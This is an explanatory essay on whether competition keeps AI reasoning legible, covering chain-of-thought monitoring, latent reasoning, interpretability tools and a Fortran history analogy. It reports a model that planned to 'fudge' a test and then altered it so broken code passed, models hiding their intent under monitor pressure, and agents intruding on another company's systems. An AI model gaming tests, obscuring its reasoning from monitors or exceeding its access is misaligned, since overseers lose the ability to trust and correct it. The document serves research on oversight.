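# Would competitive markets keep AI designs legible without mandates?

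## What a legible AI design is and when a firm would choose one

An AI system has a legible design when its makers built it so that people can follow how it reaches its outputs. Most modern systems are not legible by default. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a neural network made up of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well, and nobody can tell by looking at them why the model gave one answer rather than another. At present, the most readable part of such a system is the intermediate text that many models generate before their final answer.

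Companies that sell AI compete on ability, price and speed, and a readable design may help or hurt on each. Whether competition would keep such designs in use without government mandates depends a good deal on who is meant to read them.

### Reasoning in text

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes to itself while working towards an answer. A model repairing a faulty program may write down a guess at the fault, try a fix, record that it fails and try another before returning any code. The technique began as a way of prompting. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recount in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that asking a model to think out loud improved its abilities and moved more of the computation into ordinary language. Developers then trained "reasoning models" to work through a problem at length before acting.

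People can read this text partly because of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. A transformer produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the calculation for each token passes once up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through the token the model writes, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to go through the written text, which serves as working memory.

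Reasoning written in tokens isn't necessarily readable, since a model could in principle use English words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues attribute the readability to pretraining, when models learn from human writing and pick up a strong tendency to use words as people do.

Neither mechanism guarantees that a model will write down all its reasoning. On an easy task, the model can do the work inside the network, so any reasoning it writes down reflects a tendency rather than a need. On a hard task, the text may still contain only part of the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, separately from coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A chain of thought can be in clear English and still leave out an important step. Training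 can damage either property. The text may drift away from plain language if developers reward only correct answers, and it may stop reflecting how the model reached its decision if they reward reasoning that looks good.

The text has still been useful. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe an experiment in which a model wrote in its chain of thought that it would "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that broken code would pass. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well an overseer can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing, such as whether it will cause harm. That evidence includes the chain of thought and the record of the model's actions.

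The rival design is latent reasoning, also called neuralese, in which a model carries its intermediate results forward as internal numbers and never turns them into words. Research models of this kind exist. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that no leading developer has confirmed putting one into service, and that models range from those that need written reasoning for anything hard to those that need none. It is also not obvious that hidden reasoning defeats an overseer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes an experiment that planted hints in mathematics and question-answering tasks and tested whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on them. Latent reasoning was not always harder to monitor, and the result varied with the task and the monitor.

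### Explaining a network afterwards

An after-the-fact explanation uses a separate tool or method to explain an opaque system's behaviour once the system exists. It is usually based on the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that the weights produce as the model processes each token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built a tool at the AI developer Anthropic that turns these lists into sentences (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

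The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts the pair to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt version ĥ. The tools scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average activation every time and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

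One test used the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model had written the next line, the tool's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into numbers, and pushed the model's activations in the direction of the difference. The rhyme changed about half the time, so the descriptions are connected to the computation, but only loosely.

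The training goal doesn't require descriptions to be true, and some contain invented details. One included a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's plainer account of the same work, reports a trial in which an auditor had to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it. The tool generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so running it over all of a long transcript is impractical.

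When a task is hard enough to need written reasoning, the chain of thought is part of the calculation. The autoencoder's description is an estimate of a calculation that would have happened without it. A legible design also restricts how engineers may build the product, whereas a firm can pay for an explanation tool without changing the product. If the tools became cheap and dependable, firms would have less reason to accept those restrictions.

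Some researchers think interpretability tools could make AI designs legible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and knowing what single neurons respond to is not enough to explain why a model made a particular decision. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report that drew on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor et al. (2026) judged methods that inspect a model's internals promising but too immature to make up for losses of oversight elsewhere.

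### Four readers

The developer can see the raw chain of thought, the activations, and the training data. Much of this review is automated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to review the actions and reasoning text of another.

AI companies differ in how much of a model's chain of thought they show paying customers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what these companies offer, found that Anthropic had a setting that returned the raw chain of thought, while OpenAI supplied only summaries. Google displayed the full text in its own console but sent customers' software only a cryptographically signed marker.

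Regulators and courts can see only what the law or an agreement with the developer entitles them to see, and courts usually get involved after the harm has occurred. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not make it harder to scrutinize. The public sees only what developers publish, mainly safety documents called system cards.

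A system can be legible only to its developer, and developers have reasons to keep it that way. Davies and Bearman mention that rivals could train their own models on published reasoning, and that the raw reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend showing chains of thought to users, because developers would then face pressure to train the reasoning to look safe, and it would lose its value as evidence.

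The commercial incentives also depend on who can read the system. Debugging gets easier as long as the developer can read it, but winning over a wary customer requires that the customer can read it too. Leaking secrets is a danger mainly when the text is shared outside the firm. Competition might therefore keep a system readable for its engineers without making it readable for a judge.

### What counts as a mandate

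A mandate is a rule, set by law or by a regulator, that a system must be legible or traceable before anyone may sell or use it. (Traceability means documented links from each requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it, and back.)

General liability law differs from a mandate because it makes a firm pay for harm its product causes, whatever the design. A firm may choose a legible system because it expects to need a defence in court, but the law doesn't require it to. A large buyer, such as a hospital group or a government department buying for its own use, may refuse to purchase systems whose reasoning its staff cannot inspect, but that condition binds only the sellers who want the contract.

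A firm can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it chooses. In its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, asks companies to publish monitorability tests "as appropriate" and, "all else equal", to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". Those qualifiers let each company decide for itself when the requests apply.

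Reporting duties are closer to mandates. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and report catastrophic risk from their internal use of those models, as Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* notes. A developer could do this for a model that nobody can understand. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five indicators of monitorability, which they say would constrain only what developers report. Neither measure requires anyone to build a legible system, so a market without mandates, in the sense above, could include both, along with courts, contracts and reputations.

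### The test: B, C and E

Whether a firm will choose a legible design, and whether it should, depends on three quantities. The firm's own benefit, B, is what it gains from making its system legible. The cost, C, is what it gives up to do so. The external benefit, E, is what everyone else gains without paying the firm, such as avoided accidents.

- The firm chooses legibility when B ≥ C.
- Society gains from legibility when B + E ≥ C.
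- The dispute concerns the cases in between, where B < C ≤ B + E.

Suppose, with invented figures, that legibility costs a firm $5 million and is worth $3 million to the firm and $4 million to other people. The firm will drop it, leaving society $2 million worse off. If legibility were worth only $1 million to other people, dropping it would be the right decision for society too, and a mandate would waste $1 million.

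B has four main parts. Engineers may find and fix faults more cheaply in a system they can follow. Customers may pay more for one. A firm with a readable record may face smaller damages or lower insurance premiums. A system whose messages people can read may be easier to connect with other companies' systems. C has two parts. A legible system may perform worse, or need more computing to perform as well. Rivals may also learn how to copy it by reading its reasoning.

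The closest published version of this test is from Delaney and colleagues, who argue that the remedy depends on how the "monitorability tax", the overall cost to a developer of keeping its model monitorable, compares with the benefit to society. If "overall" means after subtracting the developer's own gains, their tax is C − B, and comparing it with E gives the same inequality rearranged. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for the extra compute or lost performance that a developer accepts to keep a model monitorable. From here on, the term has this narrower meaning, which makes the tax a part of C.

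All three quantities can vary. Legibility comes in degrees, so a firm can face the choice again with each new model. C also depends on the competition, because no seller loses customers over a handicap that every seller shares.

### Two answers

Optimists and pessimists can agree on where readable reasoning came from: developers adopted it because it made models better at hard tasks.

An optimist would find this encouraging, because engineers can check and build on steps that people can follow. Readable programming languages displaced hand-tuned machine code without any law to help them. A developer also suffers directly when it cannot see what its agents are doing. In 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's view that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them had it been running.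 The cost of staying readable may also fall. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that developers can train a model to be monitorable after its main training. On this view, B exceeds C in most cases that matter, and a mandate would mostly lock in current techniques. Korbak and colleagues, who are not complacent, similarly warn that firm commitments to preserve chains of thought in their present form could get in the way of better safety methods.

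A pessimist replies that a by-product survives only while it is profitable. Delaney and colleagues point out that abandoning human language might deliver similar performance at lower cost, in which case each developer may give it up for fear of being outcompeted, even if all of them would rather keep it. Evidence from late 2026 favours the pessimist. UK AISI's pre-release testing indicates that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) and a team at OpenAI conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent, partly because better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports the same ability growing in Anthropic's Claude Mythos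 5.2. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and drew considerable criticism. Davies and Bearman infer from OpenAI's decision to release the model anyway that reputational pressure may not be enough. These findings establish that monitorability is falling, but not that competition is the cause, since a developer with no rivals would also save money on a model that needs fewer written steps.

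## How much performance a legible AI design gives up

Competition can push a developer away from readable reasoning only if that reasoning puts its model at a disadvantage. For a model that works in text, much of the disadvantage comes from having to write the reasoning out.

### Why thinking in text is expensive

A transformer stores the state of its calculation at each token as a list of thousands of numbers. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, used 12,288 numbers, which take up almost 200,000 bits at 16 bits each. A written token is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so it carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. Much of the internal list is redundant, so the real gap is narrower. Even so, reducing the list to one token discards much of the information in it, such as how probable the second most likely token was.

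The model doesn't lose everything, because a mechanism called attention lets it look back at numbers it stored while processing earlier tokens. It still needs to write things down, as Korbak and colleagues described, because each layer can use only the numbers that lower layers produced.

Writing out its reasoning also slows a model down, because the hardware runs the whole network again for every token, including words like "so" and "however" that may add little to the answer. If the model writes 10,000 tokens before replying, the customer waits for 10,000 runs.

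### Reasoning without writing

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried the direct way around this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Their system, Coconut, starts as a model that reasons in text. Training then replaces the first written step with "continuous thoughts", then the second, and so on. During a continuous thought, the model uses its final list of numbers directly as the next input instead of choosing a word.

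Coconut's results were mixed. On a test of logical planning, it got 97% of answers right in about 14 steps, while the same small model reasoning in text got 77.5% right in about 49. On grade-school mathematics, Coconut got 34% right, against 43% for text. It was also awkward to train because it has to compute each thought before it can begin the next, whereas an ordinary model can learn from every token of a finished text in parallel.

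Recurrent depth is a milder change. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, applies the same layers several times before it produces each token. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* uses Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, as an example. The model runs each token through its 22 layers twice, feeding the output of the first pass into the second. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer network while storing the weights of only 22 layers.

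Looping reduces the memory needed for a model's weights but saves little else. Two passes through 22 layers take about as much computing as one pass through 44, and the store of numbers for earlier tokens is just as large. Nanbeige's developers found that more than two passes added little ability while making training slower and less stable. Other designs loop more. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, and a 2025 design called Mixture-of-Recursions uses a small trained router to set how many passes each token gets. In tests of Mixture-of-Recursions, an ordinary transformer performed better at the smallest size, but at larger sizes the looped design matched it and often did better. Hashim (2026) argues in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that looping is commercially attractive because a developer can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

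Coconut and recurrent depth pose different risks to an overseer. Coconut can produce as many unwritten thoughts in a row as its designers allow. A recurrent-depth model that loops twice does twice as many steps between words, but then it has to write the next word. After reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim takes this to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. But Raschka points out that a conventional network with twice as many layers would also fit Pachocki's description, so an overseer has reason to worry about added depth whether it comes from loops or layers.

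### What makes models harder to monitor

In their November 2026 study, Pachocki and the OpenAI team used two proxies to try to find out which parts of a model's development affect monitorability. The first was how well a model performs with no chain of thought, since a model that can solve a problem without one may leave nothing for a monitor to read. The second was controllability, or how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request, since a model that can do that might also be able to disguise it.

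Pretraining and architecture moved the first proxy. Models with lower perplexity reasoned better without writing, and so did models with certain architectural changes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual i-th token, and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could raise the second proxy, as could training on text from other models.

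The perplexity result matters most for the market because developers work to lower perplexity to make models better at nearly everything. If lower perplexity also makes written reasoning less necessary, a developer can end up with an illegible design without choosing one, just by improving its base model. The evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) suggests that the pattern is consistent. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI likewise attributed Astra's decline in monitorability to greater ability, and ruled out both recurrent depth and direct pressure on the chain of thought. The essay objects that OpenAI overlooked another possible cause: pretraining data may now contain many examples of AI companies monitoring chains of thought.

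Models initially had little control over their reasoning text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a standard benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a relevant keyword. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Often a model noted in its reasoning that it was breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly.

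That earlier work found that reinforcement learning made reasoning less controllable. In one open model with 7 billion weights, the controllability score fell more than tenfold during training on mathematics. The November study found that reinforcement learning can also make reasoning more controllable. Both findings can hold if the effect depends on what the training rewards, but developers no longer seem able to count on low scores.

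Neither proxy measures monitorability directly. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and following an order to use lowercase is very different from hiding a plan. OpenAI also warned that a model with low controllability could become hard to monitor for other reasons. Direct tests would be better evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decline UK AISI found in its pre-release testing was in some respects faster than the testers had expected.

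### The monitorability tax

A developer can make a model easier to monitor by starting with a weaker base model and letting it write more. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, compares a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing, and this extra computing is called the monitorability tax.

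A rough calculation shows how the tax arises. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations for every weight in the network, so an answer costs about 2 × weights × tokens. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with 100 billion weights solves a problem in 2,000 tokens:

2 × 10¹¹ × 2,000 = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations

A model with 30 billion weights reaches the same answer in 10,000 tokens:

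2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10,000 = 6 × 10¹⁴ operations

The tax is 50%. It would be zero if the smaller model could finish in about 6,700 tokens, because the larger model has 3.3 times as many weights. The customer would probably also wait longer, since the smaller model produces each token faster but writes five times as many. On the hardest problems, the smaller model may not find the answer however long it writes.

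Earlier in 2025, *CoT Monitoring* used the phrase slightly differently: the tax was giving up a training method. Rewarding a model for reasoning that a monitor approved of made it more capable and better behaved, as long as the pressure was light. Under too much pressure, the model kept cheating but hid its intent. A developer who doesn't train the chain of thought this way gives up the early gains so that the model doesn't later hide its intent.

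The performance lost by not grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning looks tolerable, and OpenAI still aims not to grade them. It discovered that it had accidentally done so while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

However, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model can learn to hide its reasoning even when training grades only the final answer. A model trained to make its answers look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too. Innocent-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces both. The paper's two remedies gave a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain in either honest reasoning or performance without a loss in the other. In that experiment, at least, keeping the reasoning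 honest didn't require worse performance.

Ordinary training sometimes makes models easier to monitor, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The gain was negligible when the training problems were too hard, though, and training with longer contexts could reduce it even while performance rose. A developer that optimised only for performance could lose some of this gain without noticing. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a framework for predicting which rewards will damage monitorability. This could at least help developers avoid losing monitorability for no benefit.

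### Training monitorability back in

*Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes a repair. Anwar, Bakker and their co-authors add a stage at the end of training that rewards the model when its reasoning text is informative about its own output. They measure this with mutual information:

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is an observer's uncertainty about the output Y before reading the reasoning R, and H(Y | R) is the observer's uncertainty afterwards. If the reasoning has no bearing on the output, reading it doesn't reduce the uncertainty and the score is zero. The method needs no labelled examples of bad behaviour and no monitor during training, so the model has no monitor to learn to fool.

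*Monitorability Is Trainable* tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its chain of thought, another had been trained against a monitor, and a third had learned from synthetic documents that changed how it reasoned. The method recovered most or all of the lost monitorability in each, and it also helped models that had not been degraded. Monitors that read the text became better at predicting unsafe responses, as did probes, which are simple detectors that read a network's activations. The chain of thought also became more relevant to the final answer.

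Compression is the case closest to commercial practice, because shorter reasoning is cheaper to run. If the repair requires longer text, the developer loses some of that saving. There is also a theoretical limit. An earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), shows that mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because a monitor may be unable to extract the information the text contains. Reasoning in a private code could score well on mutual information and still be useless to a human reader.

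The method also changes what the model tends to write but doesn't limit what it could do without writing. This helps a developer worried about careless or habitual misbehaviour. It protects less well against a model with a reason to hide something, because that model could solve the problem silently and write something else.

### Networks readable from the inside

A chain of thought leaves the network itself opaque. Building a network whose internal parts people can read is more ambitious, and so far it has meant giving up much more performance.

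In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with almost every weight forced to zero. Each part of these models connects to only a few others, so researchers can trace how a model does a simple task. In one task, a model had to close quoted text in a computer program with the right mark. The researchers traced how it detected the opening quotation mark, recorded whether it was single or double, looked back past the text in between and copied the matching type. The circuits for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally accurately.

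The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At the bottom of that range, a training run that normally costs $10 million would cost $1 billion. Better methods might lower the figure, as might better hardware, since today's chips gain little from zeros scattered through a network. The researchers also trained "bridges" that relate a sparse model to an ordinary one. A firm could use these to explain its existing product after the fact, without having to change the product.

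Guide Labs, an American start-up, aims for less detailed explanations and gives up much less performance. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that passes most of its computation through a layer of concepts. The developers defined about 33,000 concepts in advance, and the model found about 100,000 more in training. A user can see which concepts and training data contributed to a piece of text. The company says the model has about 90% of the capability of existing models and learned from less data. Some comparable models trained on up to seven times as much text, so the 10% gap is hard to attribute to the design alone, and more data might close part of it. Steerling's explanations are coarser than a traced circuit, because a list of concepts shows what contributed to a word but not how the model reasoned its way to it.

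These drawbacks would matter less if Cammarata is right that the individual neurons in ordinary networks are already mostly readable. A firm would then have no reason to build a sparse network just to get readable neurons, though it might still want one to make the connections between them readable.

### Does readability have to cost anything?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often imaginary. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models...* focuses on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a meaningful fact such as age or income.

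COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A model that fits in one sentence predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the person has more than three prior offences, is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia by adding up separate curves for each risk factor and for some pairs of factors. A doctor can inspect every curve. Given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, the model ranked the one who died as being at higher risk about 86% of the time. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read, did so about 85% of the time.

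Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that fit the data almost equally well. Noisy data with a few informative columns usually allow many such models, so at least one is likely to be simple. Rudin adds that people who can read a model notice and fix errors in their data, which improves the predictions.

The first part of the argument weakens as individual inputs become less meaningful. One pixel indicates almost nothing about which bird is in a photograph. Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, built an image classifier that supports each answer by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures (*This Looks Like That*, 2019). It was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks it was built on.

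Language is harder still, because a token's meaning depends on the words around it. Language models also keep improving as developers make them larger, which suggests that they are far from the ceiling where simple models perform as well as complex ones. A readable equivalent may exist, but the sparse transformers show that searching for one currently takes a lot of compute.

The second part of Rudin's argument applies better to language models, since engineers can use a model's written reasoning to find where an answer went wrong. Writing out reasoning also improved the models' performance, so a model gives up performance by doing it only if a more efficient method could have done as well.

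### The range of C

The performance part of C therefore runs from below zero to a factor of a thousand, depending on the kind of system.

| Legible design | Compared with | Performance given up |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model on tabular data | Opaque model on the same data | Often nothing, occasionally a small gain |
| Image classifier that compares parts of pictures | Ordinary image network | Up to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy |
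| Small language model reasoning in text | Coconut | From a gain of 9 points (mathematics) to a loss of 20 (logical planning) |
| Language model without loops | Looped model of equal depth | About twice the memory for layer weights, with similar computing |
| Steerling-8B | Existing language models | About 10% of capability, by its maker's estimate |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Ordinary model of similar ability | 100 to 1,000 times the computing |

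For the leading chatbots and coding agents, the performance a developer gives up depends on what it is trying to preserve. Keeping a model's written reasoning honest seems to require some restraint in training and perhaps an extra stage at the end. A company could do both without falling behind. But keeping written reasoning necessary would mean holding back the base model itself, and a developer that did so alone would give up the improvement its customers pay for.

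## Why readable programming won over hand-tuned code

Programmers in the 1950s faced a similar choice between code that made the most of an expensive machine and code that was easier to follow but might run more slowly. Most chose speed until IBM released Fortran in 1957. Fortran came with a compiler, a program that translates readable text into machine instructions. Within two years, the compiler was producing more than half the instructions for the computer it was built for.

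### Hand-coding and its defenders

Before 1954, nearly all programmers wrote in machine language, the numeric instructions a processor carries out, or in assembly language, which gives those instructions short names. John Backus, who led the Fortran team, called this work a "black art" in a 1978 talk (Backus, in *Transcript of Presentation*). Memory was tiny, and many machines had no built-in way to multiply decimal fractions or step through a list. Each programmer used private tricks to get around these limits.

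Programmers had good reasons to doubt that a machine could write efficient code for them. Backus (1981) recounts in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that the early "automatic programming" systems slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten. People used them anyway because they supplied operations that the hardware lacked. These operations took up most of the running time, so inefficient code elsewhere made little difference. IBM's new 704 computer had the operations built in and performed them about ten times faster, which made the inefficiency much more noticeable. Enthusiasts had also oversold the earlier systems. When the Fortran team described its plans to customers in 1954 and 1955, most didn't believe that the compiled programs would be efficient.

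The argument for trying anyway was economic. At a typical computing centre, the programmers cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging used a quarter to a half of the machine's time. If staff and machine each account for half the total cost, programming and debugging make up 62% to 75% of it. Backus expected that share to rise as computers got cheaper.

### How the compiler caught up

Backus thought Fortran would be in serious danger if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-coded ones. The team therefore treated the language as the easy part and put most of its effort into the compiler.

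Looking up a number in a table shows what the compiler had to do. Suppose a table is stored column by column, with K numbers in each column. The entry in row I and column J is at

address = start + (I − 1) + K × (J − 1)

A simple compiler would do this multiplication every time the program used the table. A good hand-coder working along a row would just add K, because the next entry was K places further on. The Fortran compiler made the same substitution in loops where I and J changed by fixed steps. It also moved calculations out of loops when repeating them was pointless. Another part of the compiler simulated the program's flow to estimate which sections would run most often. Those estimates determined which values stayed in the 704's three index registers, the fast stores that held positions in a table.

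*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) reports that the FORTRAN project took two and a half years and 18 person-years of work. The team had told customers it would take about six months. The compiler was also slow, needing about a minute to translate a program containing only the instruction STOP, according to *FORTRAN* (Backus and Heising, 1964).

Backus (1958) reported in *Automatic Programming* that users found compiled Fortran programs ran about as fast as hand-coded ones. Fortran made programs easier for their writers to read, but the machine code became harder to follow. The compiler rearranged calculations so thoroughly that its designers sometimes thought it had made a mistake, until they studied the output and found it correct.

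### How fast users switched

IBM sent Fortran to all 704 installations in April 1957. Ryckman, who had supervised computer operations at General Motors' research laboratories, recalled that Fortran accounted for 40% of the computer's work there by the end of that year (*Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*). A survey of 26 installations in April 1958 found that over half used Fortran for more than half of their problems. When someone asked Backus in 1978 why a doubtful profession had taken it up so quickly, the answer was that "mainly it was economics" (*Transcript of Question and Answer Section*).

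Ryckman's laboratory measured the savings from Fortran. Programming and coding took between a fifth and a tenth of the effort that assembly language required, and total cost, including computer time for compiling and debugging, fell by a factor of two and a half. The Service Bureau Corporation, a contract programming firm, found that a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with Fortran. These figures are better evidence than IBM's own expectations because they come from users, although Ryckman was speaking two decades later.

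It is harder to tell how much of the saving came from readability. Ryckman said Fortran was easier to read and change, but also quicker to write, easier to learn and closer to how engineers thought. One Fortran statement replaced about seven machine instructions. Engineers could also write their own programs instead of waiting for one of the laboratory's 15 to 20 full-time programmers. A language that was concise and easy to write but hard to read might have produced part of the same saving.

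### The break-even rule

A readable tool pays for itself when the labour it saves is worth more than the machine time it wastes:

H × w > M × p

H is the number of working hours saved, w the hourly wage, M the extra machine hours and p the price of a machine hour. Backus had already used this reasoning to defend Speedcoding, an earlier and slower system. According to *Anecdotal Fortran*, a forum post that quotes a history of the language, he conceded that Speedcoding's programs had faults but argued that it would often be cheaper overall.

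The rule depends only on the ratio of the two prices, r = p ÷ w. If a centre spent about as much on its 20 programmers as on its computer, and each programmer worked as many hours as the computer ran, an hour of computing cost about as much as 20 hours of programming.

Backus and colleagues described a job in which a programmer wrote 47 Fortran statements in four hours and estimated that coding by hand might have taken three days. Counting three days as 24 working hours, Fortran saved 20 hours of programming (H = 20). The program took six minutes to compile and had to be compiled again after a correction, using about 0.2 machine hours, worth four hours of programming. The net saving was therefore equivalent to 16 hours, or eight for a beginner who first had to take the one-day course.

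This assumes that the compiled program ran as fast as a hand-coded one. At half speed, it would need an extra machine hour for every hour the hand-coded version took, and the saving would be gone after a total of 48 minutes of running time over the program's life. Backus was right to worry about a compiler whose programs ran only half as fast as hand-coded ones.

Cheaper hardware changes the result. The table keeps the same job and the same compiling time, and varies only the price of the machine.

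| Price of one machine hour, in programmer hours | Break-even running time if compiled code is half as fast | Break-even running time if it is ten times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 9.8 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 0.2 | 100 hours | 11 hours |

The times in the table are for the hand-coded version. At the bottom of the table, even a poor compiler is worth using for most jobs. In 1964 Backus and Heising remarked that few people still thought inefficient compiled code would keep users away.

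Lower costs didn't necessarily reduce total spending. Ryckman noted that direct comparisons soon became meaningless because programmers used the time they saved to write larger and more complex programs.

### Structured programming

A program in a readable language can still be hard to follow. Early programmers relied on the "go to" statement, which makes the computer jump to another place in the program. With enough jumps, a reader can't tell how the computer reached a given line or what it has already done.

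The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attacked the "go to" statement in a 1968 letter, published as *Go To Statement Considered Harmful*. He argued that people are good at understanding fixed relationships but bad at picturing a process that unfolds over time, so the order of the text should match the order of events as closely as possible. This approach became known as structured programming, in which programmers use just three patterns: do one thing after another, choose between alternatives, or repeat.

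Many programmers thought this would never work for complex problems. Mills (1986), in *Structured Programming*, recalls the reaction as "You must be kidding!" Two mathematicians, Böhm and Jacopini, had already shown that the three patterns could express the logic of any flowchart, but it was still unclear whether the resulting programs would be practical.

Donald Knuth, an American computer scientist, gave a more qualified answer in *Structured Programming with go to Statements* (1974). He also wanted clear programs, but he showed that a jump sometimes made a program faster or even clearer, for example when leaving a loop as soon as a search succeeded. Because a small part of a program usually takes up most of its running time, Knuth advised programmers to ignore small efficiencies about 97% of the time and to look hard at the remaining 3%. In terms of the break-even rule, M is large in only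 a few places, and giving up readability for speed is worthwhile only in those places.

The most famous test was a system that IBM built for the *New York Times*, and delivered in 1971, to store and search the paper's archive of articles. According to a 1972 paper by IBM's Terry Baker, reprinted in IBM's *Spacelab Software Development and Integration Concepts Study Report* (1973), the system had about 85,000 lines of code and took 132 person-months. That is about 640 lines per person per month. Mills reports that it crashed once in its first year, when comparable systems often crashed several times a day. It needed 25 changes that year, and about a third of them corrected definite errors, which works out to 0.1 errors per thousand lines.

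These impressive results don't isolate the effect of readable code, because the project also tried a new team structure, a new order of development and a new way of checking programs. A librarian took over the clerical work, and the programmers were more experienced than usual. Mills cites an internal study that found productivity five times higher than on similar projects. Baker, who was more cautious, thought teams using these methods could probably double normal productivity but wasn't sure they would work on large projects.

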